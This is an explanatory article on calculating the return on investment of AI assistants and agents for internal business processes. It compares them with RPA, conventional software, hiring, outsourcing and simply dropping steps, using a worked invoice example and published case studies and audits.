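# Return on investment from automating business processes with AI, compared with the alternatives that do not use AI

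## What return on investment means and what AI is compared with

Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from a project relative to the money spent on it. Firms have long calculated it for machines, buildings and software, and they now want to calculate it for the artificial intelligence (AI) they use for internal work such as answering queries, processing documents and writing code. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing a baseline, because an AI system that looks cheap compared with employing clerks may look expensive compared with a short script.

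### One process, four kinds of software

A business process is a series of steps that a firm repeats to get a piece of work done, such as paying a supplier. When an invoice arrives by e-mail, a clerk types the supplier, the amount and the due date into the accounting system, checks them against the order and the delivery note, asks a manager to approve the payment, and schedules it. Most invoices go through in minutes, but a few take longer because, for example, the order number is missing or the supplier has billed for twelve chairs and delivered ten. The clerk then has to write to someone and wait for a reply.

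Conventional software deals with this by passing data directly between systems. If the supplier sends the invoice in an agreed electronic format, a program can match it to the order and release the payment with no manual work. But someone has to build or buy that link, and often has to change the systems at both ends.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows fixed rules to click, copy and type in other programs as a clerk would, so a company does not have to rebuild its accounting system. Van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, calls it "the poor man's workflow management solution" because it costs less than traditional automation. It can therefore be worth using for routine work that would not otherwise justify the expense. But when a page layout changes, the software may no longer find the right box, and somebody has to repair the rules.

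An AI assistant helps a worker who still does the job. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write text. The clerk might ask it to pull the total out of a badly scanned invoice or to draft the letter about the missing chairs, and then check the result. An AI agent is also built on a language model, but it carries out several steps of the task by itself, using software tools. It opens the e-mail, reads the invoice whatever its layout, looks up the order, enters the payment, and hands doubtful cases to a person, which is called escalation.

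An assistant saves time for an employee the firm still pays, so its value depends on how that time is used. An agent can handle whole cases in place of an employee, but the firm then pays to run the model and check its work.

Actual products mix these types. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes RPA and workflow platforms that now include ready-made blocks for calling AI agents. These agents draft replies to customers, summarise incoming messages or route them to the right staff member. A firm comparing "AI" with "RPA" therefore has to specify which steps run on fixed rules and which run on a model.

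### ROI, payback period and net present value

Suppose an AI agent for the invoices costs $10,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run, saves work worth $8,000 a year, and lasts three years. Over its life it brings in $24,000 and costs $16,000, a gain of $8,000. There are two common ways to turn that gain into a ratio. One counts the running costs as part of the investment:

ROI = (total benefit − total cost) ÷ total cost = (24,000 − 16,000) ÷ 16,000 = 50%

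The other nets the running costs from the benefit and divides by the initial outlay alone:

ROI = (total benefit − running costs − initial outlay) ÷ initial outlay = (24,000 − 6,000 − 10,000) ÷ 10,000 = 80%

From here on, ROI means the version that divides by the initial outlay. The US Department of Transportation (2024) recommends a similar calculation in its guidance for grant applicants on benefit-cost ratios, which are benefits divided by costs. When an agency is choosing projects under a constrained budget, only the upfront costs go in the denominator, and operating and maintenance costs are subtracted from the benefits in the numerator. Subtracting one from that ratio gives the ROI used here, apart from discounting. A manager with a fixed project budget for the year is in much the same position as the agency.

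The accounting rate of return is similar to ROI but covers a single year. OpenStax's *Evaluate the Payback and Accounting Rate of Return in Capital Investment Decisions*, a textbook chapter, defines it as a project's extra income, including cost savings, minus its extra expenses, all divided by the initial investment. The expenses include depreciation, the share of the outlay that accountants write off each year. For the invoice agent, the yearly gain is $8,000 − $2,000 − $3,333, or about $2,667, which is 27% of the outlay. Over three years the return is 80%, so an ROI quoted without its period could be either figure.

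Dividing by the outlay alone can inflate the ROI of a rented AI service, which may cost little to start but more later, as the firm pays for each use of the model. If the agent in the example instead cost $1,000 to set up and $5,000 a year to run, the total cost would still be $16,000 and the gain $8,000, but the ROI would rise from 80% to 800%. Similarly, *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, warns that counting an effect as a benefit rather than a cost changes the benefit-cost ratio but not the net value. It is safer to quote the ratio together with the sum of money behind it. Some authors also use "ROI" for figures that are not ratios. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes a "risk-adjusted ROI" for AI projects, measured in dollars, that adds up benefits and reduced risks and subtracts new risks and lifetime costs.

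The payback period is the time a project takes to recover its initial outlay. When the net saving is the same every year, the formula is:

Payback period = initial outlay ÷ yearly net saving = 10,000 ÷ (8,000 − 2,000) = 1.67 years, or 20 months

If savings build up slowly, the firm adds them year by year until they cover the outlay. Cost savings count just as sales do. In one OpenStax example, equipment that cuts yearly production costs from $120,000 to $80,000 brings in $40,000 a year. Payback leaves out everything after the break-even date, so an agent that stopped working after two years could have the same payback period as one that ran for ten.

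Net present value (NPV) takes in the whole life of the project and also the timing. It is the sum of future gains and costs, each discounted to today's money, minus the initial outlay. Discounting reflects the fact that a firm could put a dollar it has today to some other use in the meantime. At a rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in one year is worth 1 ÷ 1.10, or 91 cents, now. With r for the rate:

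NPV = net saving in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + net saving in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + net saving in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³ − initial outlay

For the invoice agent, the three discounted savings are about $5,455, $4,959 and $4,508, and the NPV is about $4,920. A positive NPV means the project earns more than the 10% the firm assumed it could get elsewhere. The choice of rate can matter a lot. The UK government uses 3.5% a year after inflation for most public projects, which makes £1,000 in year five worth £842 today. Companies often require a higher rate. Because NPV is an amount and ROI is a ratio, they can rank options differently.

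### The comparator

The $8,000 a year in the example is what the clerk's work costs now minus what it would cost with the agent. Comparing the same agent with a different option would change the figure. The option against which a firm calculates a return is called the comparator.

It need not be the present way of working, and it is not the same thing as the baseline, which is the measured cost, time and quality of the work before the change. A firm needs a baseline to know where it started. Without one, as Huwyler points out, it will credit any later improvement to the AI. But a baseline describes only one of the options. For the invoices there are at least six:

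- Leaving things as they are. This is less passive than it sounds. Business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", in the words of the UK government: people go on adapting, existing budgets go on paying for improvements, and the arrangement has costs and risks of its own. Overstate those costs and almost any proposal looks attractive.
- Removing the step. If a manager approves every invoice under $50 without reading it, the firm could stop asking for the approval.
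- Conventional software, such as an electronic link to the largest suppliers, which the firm can build or buy off the shelf.
- RPA, in the form of a script that copies invoice data into the accounting system.
- Hiring another clerk, or a part-timer for the end of the month.
- Outsourcing, which usually means paying another company a price per invoice.

Suppose the firm considers the script, which would cost $4,000 to set up and $1,000 a year to run. It could handle three invoices in four, leaving the unusual ones to the clerk, and would save $6,000 a year. Over three years, before discounting, the firm would gain $18,000 − $3,000 − $4,000, or $11,000. The AI agent, which handled every invoice, gained $8,000. Both are better than the present process, but compared with the script, the agent loses $3,000, because over three years it costs $6,000 more to set up and $3,000 more to run, and saves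 only $6,000 more.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a small test in Brazil. A breast specialist had been downloading patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's web portal. The researchers built an RPA script and an AI agent to do this and ran both on the same 69 patients, twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3.0 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 18.7 cents. The script was also slightly more accurate in deciding which documents to fetch, at 98.9% against 96.5%. But 19 cents is very little compared with the cost of a specialist's time, so a clinic that compared the agent only with manual downloading could have bought it and been satisfied.

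The result does not make RPA the better choice everywhere. The portal was stable, which suits RPA's fixed rules, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The costs cover computing and model use but not the work of building or repairing either system. At this scale, that work could determine which system costs less. The gap of 16 cents per report comes to about $22 over the roughly 140 reports in the test, which is less than a few hours of programming would cost. One redesign of the portal might therefore reverse the ranking. At 100,000 reports, the gap would be nearly $16,000, and a repair or two would matter much less.

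Showing that AI is the best use of the money takes much more evidence than showing that it beats the present way of working. The AI system has to beat the other ways of doing the same work to the same standard. It may also have to beat projects unrelated to invoices, because most organisations have more possible projects than they can fund, according to a textbook from the University of Cincinnati Press. The comparison should exclude money already spent. A firm that has paid for an AI licence it cannot cancel should ignore the fee, but it should still count the staff time needed to put the licence to use, since those people could be doing something else.

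The UK government's procedure includes this wider comparison. Officials analyse about five options in detail, normally including business as usual and a "do minimum", which only just meets the objective. Comparing a more expensive option with the do minimum shows whether the extra spending adds anything worthwhile. For a firm considering an AI agent, the do minimum could well be a script or a change to the approval rules.

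Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, apply the same thinking to AI projects in companies. Their rating scheme gives the lowest mark for value to a project that offers only a marginal gain over the best existing alternative. If a cheap solution is already in place, the payoff is smaller, however well the AI works. They also rate the likelihood of success separately from the value and the investment, because a single ROI estimate tends to hide it. In 2019, managers at Compass, an American property brokerage, found two proposed AI products about equally attractive, and a simple estimate could not separate them. One flagged which of a broker's contacts were likely to sell their homes. The company built it, and it later accounted for a nine-figure sum in yearly commission revenue. The other predicted how long a house would take to sell at a given price. The company shelved it, partly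 because it lacked data that could isolate the effect of price. Provost and Ipeirotis took part in those decisions and describe them in hindsight, so the example illustrates their method but does not test it.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey that productivity is the main reason practitioners give for deploying AI agents. Of those with agents in production or pilot use, 80% named it. Yet only 39% compared their agents with existing software or with people doing the work.

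## Recording what a task costs now

Before a firm can compare an AI system with its present way of working, it has to find out what that costs. The accounts rarely show this, because they record what a clerk earns but not how much of the week the clerk spends on invoices. A clerk who also answers the phone and chases late deliveries may not know either.

Governments face the same problem when they estimate what official paperwork costs businesses, and many of them use a method from the Netherlands called the Standard Cost Model. In Northern Ireland's version, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Measuring Administrative Costs* (2014), officials multiply the hourly cost of the person doing an activity by the time it takes, and then by the number of times businesses do it each year. For one process in one firm, this comes down to:

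Yearly cost = hourly labour cost × hours per case × cases per year

The department calls its results indicative because they come from small samples, but they still show where the large costs are. Indicative results from a small sample are also enough for most decisions a firm makes about a single process.

### The boundary and the cases

The first step is to decide where the process starts and ends. For the invoices, it might start when the e-mail arrives and end when the supplier has received the right amount. Measuring only until the clerk schedules the payment would be easier, but it would leave out the phone calls about wrong payments.

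*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much the measured time for a task depends on where timing stops. An analyst takes 90 minutes to write a one-page brief by hand with figures from three companies' filings. Given an AI draft, one analyst checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft and accepts it without checking, which takes only six minutes but passes the two wrong figures on to someone else. Lijo therefore times both ways of working until someone uses the output, and counts the errors that get through. The same applies to a baseline without AI, since a clerk can also save time by not checking.

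The boundary has to include everyone who works on a case, including the manager who approves the invoice and the warehouse worker who confirms that only ten chairs came. Otherwise the firm could count an hour saved for the clerk and miss the hour the warehouse spent answering the AI agent's questions. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) makes this point about project reviews in large companies, where getting hold of a complete file is separate work from reading it and giving an opinion. A firm that has automated the reading cannot count the work of collecting the file as replaced.

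The firm should next count the cases, ideally over a whole year, or at least over a period that includes a month-end. The count should include the difficult cases, because their share of the labour can be much larger than their share of the cases. In an example of Canale's, 20% of cases account for 40% of the work. A firm may decide to automate only the easy cases, but it should say so in advance, because dropping hard cases after the system has failed on them changes the task.

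Suppose the firm in the invoice example handles 2,400 invoices a year, and one in four is an exception with a missing order number or a wrong quantity. A baseline might look like this:

| | Invoices a year | Minutes each | Hours a year | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,800 | 5 | 150 | $6,000 |
| Exceptions | 600 | 15 | 150 | $6,000 |
| All | 2,400 | 7.5 on average | 300 | $12,000 |

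A script that handles only the ordinary invoices would take over three-quarters of the cases but half of the work.

The $40 is the fully loaded labour cost per hour worked. Suppose the clerk earns $45,000, taxes and benefits add $13,000, and space, equipment and a share of the supervisor's cost add $8,000, for a total of $66,000. After holidays, sickness, breaks and training, the clerk works perhaps 1,650 hours a year, which gives $40 an hour. Dividing the salary alone by 2,080 paid hours would give about $22. The Northern Irish officials calculate their hourly rate in much the same way, from the median wage for the job, the employer's other payroll costs and a percentage for overheads. They also base the time on a "normally efficient" business, leaving out unusually fast and slow ones, and a firm should likewise avoid timing only its best clerk.

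### Handling time, waiting time and errors

Handling time is the time people spend working on a case, and waiting time is the time the case spends in a queue. An invoice might need seven minutes of work and still take nine days to pay. Only the seven minutes belong in the labour cost. The firm should separately record the costs of the delay, such as late fees and lost discounts for early payment.

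Elapsed time and labour time are easy to confuse when an AI system is fast. Developers told Pan and colleagues that agents taking several minutes were still ten times faster than people, especially where a team was short of staff and the task was secondary to someone's main job. Part of that gap is probably time the task spends waiting for a person to start it. If an agent answers in five minutes and a colleague would have answered tomorrow, the firm gets the answer a day sooner but may have saved only ten minutes of labour.

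To measure the error rate, someone who didn't do the work has to check a sample of finished cases. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, and keeps the checker from knowing whether a case came from the old method or the new one. Rare errors are hard to measure with a small sample, since a process with an error rate of nearly 3% could still produce a hundred invoices in a row without a mistake.

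The cost of an error is often the hardest number to get. It includes the time to correct the mistake, any money lost, and the time of whoever found it. If nobody knows the figure, the firm can work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

Break-even cost of an error = time saved per case ÷ extra errors per case

In the invoice example, the AI agent saves work worth $8,000 a year, which is 200 hours, or five minutes per invoice. Suppose it also lets through two more wrong payments per hundred invoices than the clerk does. If each wrong payment takes more than 250 minutes (5 ÷ 0.02), or about four hours, to sort out, the agent creates more work than it saves, even before counting what the firm pays for it. Most managers could say whether a wrong payment takes them longer than that.

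When a cost is unknown, a range of values can be used instead. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that spent about $7,800 a month on raters to evaluate its AI agents. The firm later received an estimated 428 fewer support tickets a month than it otherwise would have, but the cost of a ticket was unknown. At $100 a ticket, the programme covered its cost if it caused 18% of the reduction. At $25, it had to have caused 73%. Engineers who know the system can reasonably judge whether 18% is plausible, even without a precise return.

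### Where the figures come from

Firms can get these numbers from their software, by having an observer time the work, or by asking staff. *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost* (Huebschmann, Trinkley and colleagues, 2022) compares such methods for health clinics, and most of the cost ratings below are based on its ratings. The rating for process mining is a rough judgement that assumes the firm already keeps usable logs.

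| Method | Cost | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps from the software staff use | Low to collect, moderate to high to set up | Too long if a window stays open while nobody works; blind to work done elsewhere |
| Process mining | Low to moderate | Can count work before the recorded start as waiting |
| Timed samples by an observer | High, especially for rare tasks | People may work differently under observation; a short sample can miss busy periods |
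| Timesheets | Moderate | Too much productive time, too little waiting |
| Staff estimates of the time per task | Moderate | Unreliable for rare tasks, and sometimes too long for easy ones |

Process mining reconstructs how cases move through a process from the event logs that business software keeps. A log needs at least a case number, an activity name and a timestamp, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Log-Based Process Performance Analysis Techniques* (2018). With one timestamp per activity, an analyst can count cases, see the order of the steps and find invoices that went back for a second approval. To separate processing time from waiting time, the analyst needs both a start and an end time for every activity. *Why am I Waiting?* (2022) defines waiting time as the time from when a step could have begun until its recorded start, and processing time as the time from that start to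 completion. An analyst can calculate error rates only if the log marks each case that went wrong, and someone may have to add those marks from another system.

The recorded start time is the least reliable part of the log. If a clerk spends 20 minutes looking for an order number before opening the invoice in the accounting system, the log will show those 20 minutes as waiting and the work itself as very quick. *Repairing Activity Start Times to Improve Business Process Simulation* (2022) proposes a way to count such time as processing. Some earlier methods, designed for logs that contain only end times, assume that a step began when the previous one ended, and substitute a typical duration if the result is implausibly long. These repairs are useful, but they produce estimates, which are worth checking by watching a clerk work for a morning.

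Researchers usually judge the other methods against direct observation. McElwee, Cresswell and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, used it to test timesheets at health facilities in Senegal. Observers followed seven stockroom managers for two days each and wrote down everything they did. The managers filled in a timesheet at the end of each day. The observers recorded an average of 2 hours 43 minutes of productive work a day, compared with 5 hours 13 minutes on the timesheets. Waiting for clients took up 36% of the day in the observers' records and 5% on the timesheets.

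A baseline built on those timesheets would have nearly doubled the estimated cost of the work and made any software that replaced it look about twice as good. But the managers divided their productive time among tasks in about the same proportions as the observers did. Timesheets may therefore be good enough for estimating what share of the work goes on invoices, if the firm gets the total hours from somewhere else. Observation also cost more than twice as much as timesheets. The sample was only seven people, though, and these managers filled in their timesheets straight after a day under observation, with an observer there to help, so ordinary timesheets could well be less accurate.

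*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions of how long individual tasks would take with the actual times. For work without AI, the two did not differ significantly overall, but people overestimated the time for easy tasks. Easy, repetitive tasks are often the ones a firm wants to automate.

One simple check is to ask staff about all their tasks and see whether the times add up to a working day. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, built this condition into their estimates for nearly 18,000 tasks in American occupations. They also asked a language model directly how long tasks take, but found the answers inconsistent and used it only to judge which of two tasks takes longer. A chatbot is therefore probably a poor source for a firm's baseline.

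The firm can also work from the top down, dividing a department's total cost by the number of cases. *Cost of TB services*, a study of tuberculosis care in several countries, used both this method and the step-by-step one. The top-down costs were generally higher because they included staff and facilities that were idle part of the time. If the accounts department costs $200,000 a year and its tasks add up to $150,000, the remaining $50,000 is either idle time or work that nobody mentioned.

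### Bespoke internal tasks

The current cost of processing invoices is relatively easy to record because invoices are numbered, they pass through one system, and thousands of firms process them in a similar way. Much internal work is bespoke, meaning its steps, data and standards are particular to one firm, so no outside benchmark or price fits it. Firms are now giving a good deal of this bespoke work to AI agents.

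One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built an agent for human-resources (HR) support (C17 in the study's text, though its list of cases has human resources as C03). The agent replaced a mixture of company documents, manual procedures, and older HR software without a language model. The team could measure outcomes such as the time to complete a task, but found it hard to isolate the old arrangement's technical performance and compare it with the agent's.

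An employee who wants to know how much parental leave they can take might search the intranet for 15 minutes, ask a colleague who had a baby last year, and then write to HR. An HR officer looks up the contract in one program and the policy in a folder, and perhaps asks a manager about the dates. The HR software records only the contract look-up, so a baseline taken from its log would miss most of the work, including all the time the employee spent.

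To count such work, the firm has to track requests rather than departments. For example, it could ask everyone who handles any of the next 50 leave questions to record the minutes they spend on it. Huebschmann and colleagues describe a convenient way to do this by adding a time field to the record staff already fill in, so that they enter the figure while they still remember it.

Bespoke work is also often a small part of several jobs. If twelve managers each spend 20 minutes a week collecting figures for a board report, that takes about 200 hours over a working year, compared with 300 for the whole invoice process. But managers are unlikely to think of 20 minutes as a cost, and if they round it up to half an hour, the total rises by 50%.

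Lists of duties are not much help in working out what a task costs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the US government's database of occupations records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes each time. One widely used estimate is that language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate that those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. A firm that treats the share of tasks an agent can do as a share of the payroll could therefore overestimate what those tasks cost.

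Quality is even harder to record. A payment is either right or wrong, but judging a reply about parental leave takes an expert, and experts disagree. In some fields, mistakes become clear later. Developers of AI agents for insurance told Pan and colleagues that they learn of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, a process that is slow and difficult to automate. Time alone can be a poor measure of such work. Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered a trial at a large company that compares bespoke agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot assistant. The main outcome is the quality of the work, and timing is secondary.

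Sometimes nobody did the work before. About a quarter of the teams that answered this question in the survey by Pan and colleagues described their systems as new, with nothing meaningful to compare them with. An agent that reads every customer complaint and writes a weekly summary might replace no one, because the firm used to leave most complaints unread. The old labour cost is then zero. The cost of a person reading them all should be entered only if the firm would have hired that person. Otherwise, the return has to come from the value of the summary, since there is no labour cost to save.

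### Substitutes for a missing baseline

When a firm has no record of the old process, the best substitute is usually to run the old and new processes side by side on the same cases. For example, HR staff answer each question as usual, the AI agent drafts an answer that nobody sends, and an expert marks both without knowing which is which. This measures the time and quality of both processes on the same mix of easy and hard requests. However, the firm pays for the work twice, and it can run the comparison only while the old process still exists. Staff who know about the comparison may also take more care than usual. Because nobody receives the agent's answers, the firm can't learn what follow-up questions they would have caused.

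A timed sample before launch is cheaper and far better than nothing. But a two-week sample in February will miss the leave requests that come in before summer and the complicated case that turns up twice a year and takes three days.

A firm can get a real price for a task, without measuring anything, by asking another company to quote for the same output. The quote covers only part of the cost, though. In an example in the Northern Irish manual, an accountant charges £6,000 for a company's annual statement, and the owner still spends two hours, worth £140, gathering the information. The internal share is likely to be much larger for bespoke work, because an outsider does not know the firm's systems or people. The quote is also the cost of an alternative rather than what the task costs now, so a firm that would never pay that price does not save that amount by automating.

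If nobody did the work before, the firm can ask the manager who uses the output how much they would pay to keep it. Unlike the labour figures, the answer is an estimate of the output's value. But a manager who likes the project can name any sum if they don't have to pay it, so the answer is more believable if the money comes out of their own budget.

Past cases marked by experts provide a baseline for quality. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues built sets of these from old support tickets, system logs and test cases. This can be slow. One team took months to put together about 40 scenarios and another six months to reach roughly 100. The experts should mark the staff's original answers as well as the agent's. Otherwise, the firm might know that the agent gets 85% right but not whether the staff got 80% or 95%. Old cases contain little about how long the work took, and they go out of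 date when the rules change.

For something like the HR agent, timing a sample of requests and marking a set of past answers would probably be enough. Neither measure is precise, but each captures something the other misses, and the firm could collect both before switching anything off.

### Signs of a bad baseline

Many baselines are compiled after the launch, when somebody asks what the project has achieved. By then nobody can watch the old process, so the figures come from memory, often from people who supported the purchase, and tend to be round and undated. The firm should look for evidence from before the launch, such as tickets, e-mails, overtime records or a temporary worker's invoices, and check the remembered hours against it.

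A firm can easily detect a baseline that covers only easy cases by comparing its case count with the number in the accounting system. If the firm times only ordinary invoices and applies the five minutes to all 2,400, it gets 200 hours a year instead of 300 and understates the cost of the present process. The opposite error overstates the saving from the new system. If a script handles the 1,800 ordinary invoices and the firm credits it with the overall average of 7.5 minutes each, the saving comes out at $9,000, although the clerk spent only $6,000 worth of time on them.

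Missing rework is harder to spot. An error rate of zero is one sign, and so is a process that ends when the clerk presses "send". Leaving corrections out of either the old process or the new one makes that process look cheaper than it is. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists correction and rework, supervision, maintenance and the expected harm from errors among the demands to count before judging an agent's value to an organisation. For the invoices, the firm could search last year's records for credit notes, duplicate payments and second e-mails to the same supplier, and ask the clerk how long each took.

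## Costing the options that do not use AI

In the running example, the firm spends $12,000 a year on labour to process its invoices, so no option can save more than that in labour. The saving from each option also depends on what the firm has already changed. There is no point in automating a step the firm could drop, and a new clerk may have little to do once the easy invoices are processed automatically. It therefore makes sense to cost the options that remove work first, and then the options that change how the remaining work is done.

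### Dropping or simplifying the step

The mobile phone company Telefónica O2 tried most of these options in Britain between 2004 and 2015. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the company looked for work it could stop doing before it automated anything. For years, staff had checked hundreds of thousands of orders to see whether they had gone out, although the ordering process was 99.99% accurate. The company stopped the checks, simplified other processes and brought its outsourcing provider onshore for closer contact. Together, these changes cut the number of staff by 10%.

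A firm can judge a check by its cost per error found. If confirming a phone order takes one minute at $40 an hour, and one order in 10,000 is wrong, staff spend 167 hours, or about $6,700, to find each error. Sending the customer another phone would cost much less. But the same check would be worth doing on payments of $50,000 each if one in 10,000 would otherwise be lost, because it would cost 67 cents per payment and prevent an average loss of $5.

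Dropping a step costs little apart from the time spent finding out who relies on it and the errors that get through afterwards. It goes wrong when the step had a purpose nobody wrote down. A manager who approves every invoice may never reject one, but staff might order more things for themselves if they knew nobody was looking. To test this, the firm could stop approvals in one department for three months and then review the invoices.

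Simplifying means keeping the step but making it easier. In the invoice example, exceptions take ten minutes longer than ordinary invoices, often because the order number is missing. If buyers always gave suppliers the number, and this turned 200 exceptions a year into ordinary invoices, the firm would save 33 hours, or about $1,300.

Automating one step can make another unnecessary. Once O2 automated unblocking customers' accounts after a SIM card change, it no longer needed a manual check that someone had removed the block. So the list is worth reviewing again after each change.

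### Settings, modules and conventional software

The firm may already own software that can do the job. Many accounting programs can match an invoice to an order and release the payment if the amounts agree within, say, 2%. Turning this on takes a few hours of configuration and testing. A paid module adds a subscription, often priced per user or per document, and the firm must also move data and train staff. Modules suit work that thousands of firms do in much the same way. They work badly when the firm's own process differs from the one the supplier designed for, because staff then keep a separate spreadsheet for everything that does not fit.

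If no product fits, the firm can have conventional software written. It then pays for working out the rules, programming, connecting the systems, testing and hosting, and for upkeep as long as the program is in use. This option suits large volumes and stable rules, especially where both systems have an official interface for exchanging data, because a new page layout then won't break the connection. The main risk is that the firm spends most of the money before it knows whether the program is any good.

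O2 compared this option with RPA. It already owned a business process management system, which is software for building workflows that exchange data with a company's other systems, and its IT department questioned the need for RPA as well. O2 tried each approach on two processes, and both trials included replacing a customer's SIM card. The RPA trial took two weeks and the workflow trial three. RPA for ten processes was projected to pay back in 10 months and bring in nearly £1 million over three years, while the workflow system would take up to three years to pay back and bring in nothing by then.

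Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to staffing. The workflow system needed developers from the IT department, whereas the back office could build the RPA scripts with process-improvement staff it already employed, at no extra cost to its budget. But those staff could have been improving other processes. Counting their time as a cost would have narrowed the gap, though the case study lacks the detail needed to calculate by how much.

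### Robotic process automation

An RPA budget has to cover licences, the computers the scripts run on, building and testing, repairs, and the staff who deal with what the scripts cannot handle. It should also include security. MeriTalk's *OIG GSA Needs to Strengthen Security of RPA Program* reports that bots (software robots) at one US agency did not comply with the agency's own security requirements. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit of the US tax authority, recommended allocating both direct and indirect costs to each bot to show its true cost.

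Robotic process automation (RPA) suits mature, high-volume processes with clear rules. O2 automated a process only if doing so would save at least three full-time staff. A process could meet that threshold with more than 1,000 short cases a week or about 30 long ones a day. The invoice process in the example takes 300 hours a year, less than a fifth of one person's time, so O2 would not have automated it.

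Writing a complete set of rules is harder than it looks. When O2 first took advance orders for the iPhone, some customers placed the same order several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that they wanted one phone, but the bots sent several. O2 had to add what its head of back office called "common sense" rules, which it had not needed when people did the work. Staff also still have to handle the exceptions, which make up half of the work in the invoice example.

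Bots also break when the screens they use change. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* reports a May 2022 survey in which 69% of respondents had a broken bot at least once a week, and 41% said a repair took more than five hours. Robocorp, a vendor in the same market, commissioned the survey. QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms success in scaling RPA* reports another survey, in which 45% of respondents had broken bots at least once a week and a repair usually took a day.

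These figures describe whole organisations. A company with 200 bots would have one breaking every week even if each bot ran for nearly four years between failures. For a single script, counting how often the screens changed last year is a better guide. If they changed twice, and each repair takes a programmer five hours at $60 an hour, upkeep costs $600 a year. In the invoice example, that would leave $400 of the script's $1,000 yearly running cost for licences and hosting.

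### Published returns on RPA

Lacity and colleagues report that by April 2015 O2 had more than 160 bots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. They put the payback period at 12 months and the three-year ROI at 650% to 800%, the kind of figure people often quote in favour of RPA. If savings were the same every year, a project with a 12-month payback would earn three times its outlay in three years, which is an ROI of 200%. To reach 650%, the savings in the second and third years would have to average more than three times those in the first. That is possible, since O2 began with 20 bots and kept adding more, but adding bots also means paying for more licences.

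SSON's *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%* gives the net benefit as £950,000. If the ROI is the net benefit divided by the cost, O2 spent about £120,000 to £146,000, or less than £1,000 for each of the 160 bots. More likely, the ratio covers just the early part of the programme or leaves out some of the costs.

Blue Prism, which sold O2 the software, sponsored the research. It also sponsored the same team's case studies of a business services company (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig's *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*) and a European utility (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig's *Robotic Process Automation*). The O2 study includes unflattering details, such as the iPhone orders and bots that at first worked two to three times slower than people. But it presents O2 as a success for others to learn from, and a collection of successes cannot show what the average buyer gets.

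HUD OIG's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), an evaluation by the US housing department's inspector general, compared the department's claims about its bots with users' accounts. The department had reported 14 bots in production, saving 13,644 hours a year, but the inspectors found seven, saving about 1,015 hours. Of the others, two had been abandoned without ever being used, three were finished but not in use, and two were double-counted. One bot saved 24 hours a year instead of the expected 2,100.

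The department spent at least $489,885 on a bot that it expected to save 100 hours a year. Even if each hour saved were worth $100, the bot would take 49 years to pay back its cost. The department had no process for measuring savings and relied on early estimates from the offices that wanted the bots. It also depended on contractors, and when it stopped funding the main contract in March 2022, its own staff could not properly maintain the working bots.

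The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings and purchasing for the US government, claimed that its robotic process automation (RPA) bots freed more than 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general (GSA OIG) reported in November 2023 that the agency lacked evidence for this claim. A later follow-up, *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*, found that the agency had taken appropriate action. The GSA may well have saved a great deal despite the missing evidence, but a firm that uses published RPA returns as a comparator should treat them as the upper end of the range and rely more on a trial with its own cases.

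### Hiring, training and outsourcing

A firm that hires has to pay for recruitment and for the weeks before the new employee is fully useful, on top of the fully loaded labour cost. People suit work that is varied, calls for judgement, or has rules that are about to change. But a new hire can add far more hours than the firm needs. If the firm's invoices grew by half, the extra work would take 150 hours a year, or $6,000 at the full hourly cost, but a half-time clerk would cost about $33,000. Overtime or a few days of temporary help would be much cheaper, and a clerk with spare time might do the extra work at no added cost. Changing staff numbers is also slow, whereas O2 could double its bots almost at once before a product launch and scale back afterwards.

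Training costs less than hiring and can make other options possible. Two members of O2's back office, who had never automated anything, learned to build bots in about three months with almost no help. They and a third colleague then automated 15 core processes. The firm loses much of this investment if the people leave, and a process that only one person understands stops when that person is ill.

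Outsourcing turns most of the cost into a price per hour or per case. It suits work that the firm can describe in writing and hand over complete. O2 moved much of its back office to a provider in India in 2004, and by 2009 the provider had 375 people on the work. O2's head of back office said, "Low cost wasn’t so low anymore." Indian wages were rising, and the contract paid mainly by the hour, so the provider had little reason to spend fewer hours on each case. O2 offered to share the savings if the provider automated the work, but the provider declined after looking into it for six months.

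Outsourcing may still have been a good deal even though the bill grew. Offshore work rose from about 400,000 transactions a month to more than a million, while the provider's staff on the account grew from 200 in 2005 to 375. If those figures cover roughly the same years, each transaction came to require less labour.

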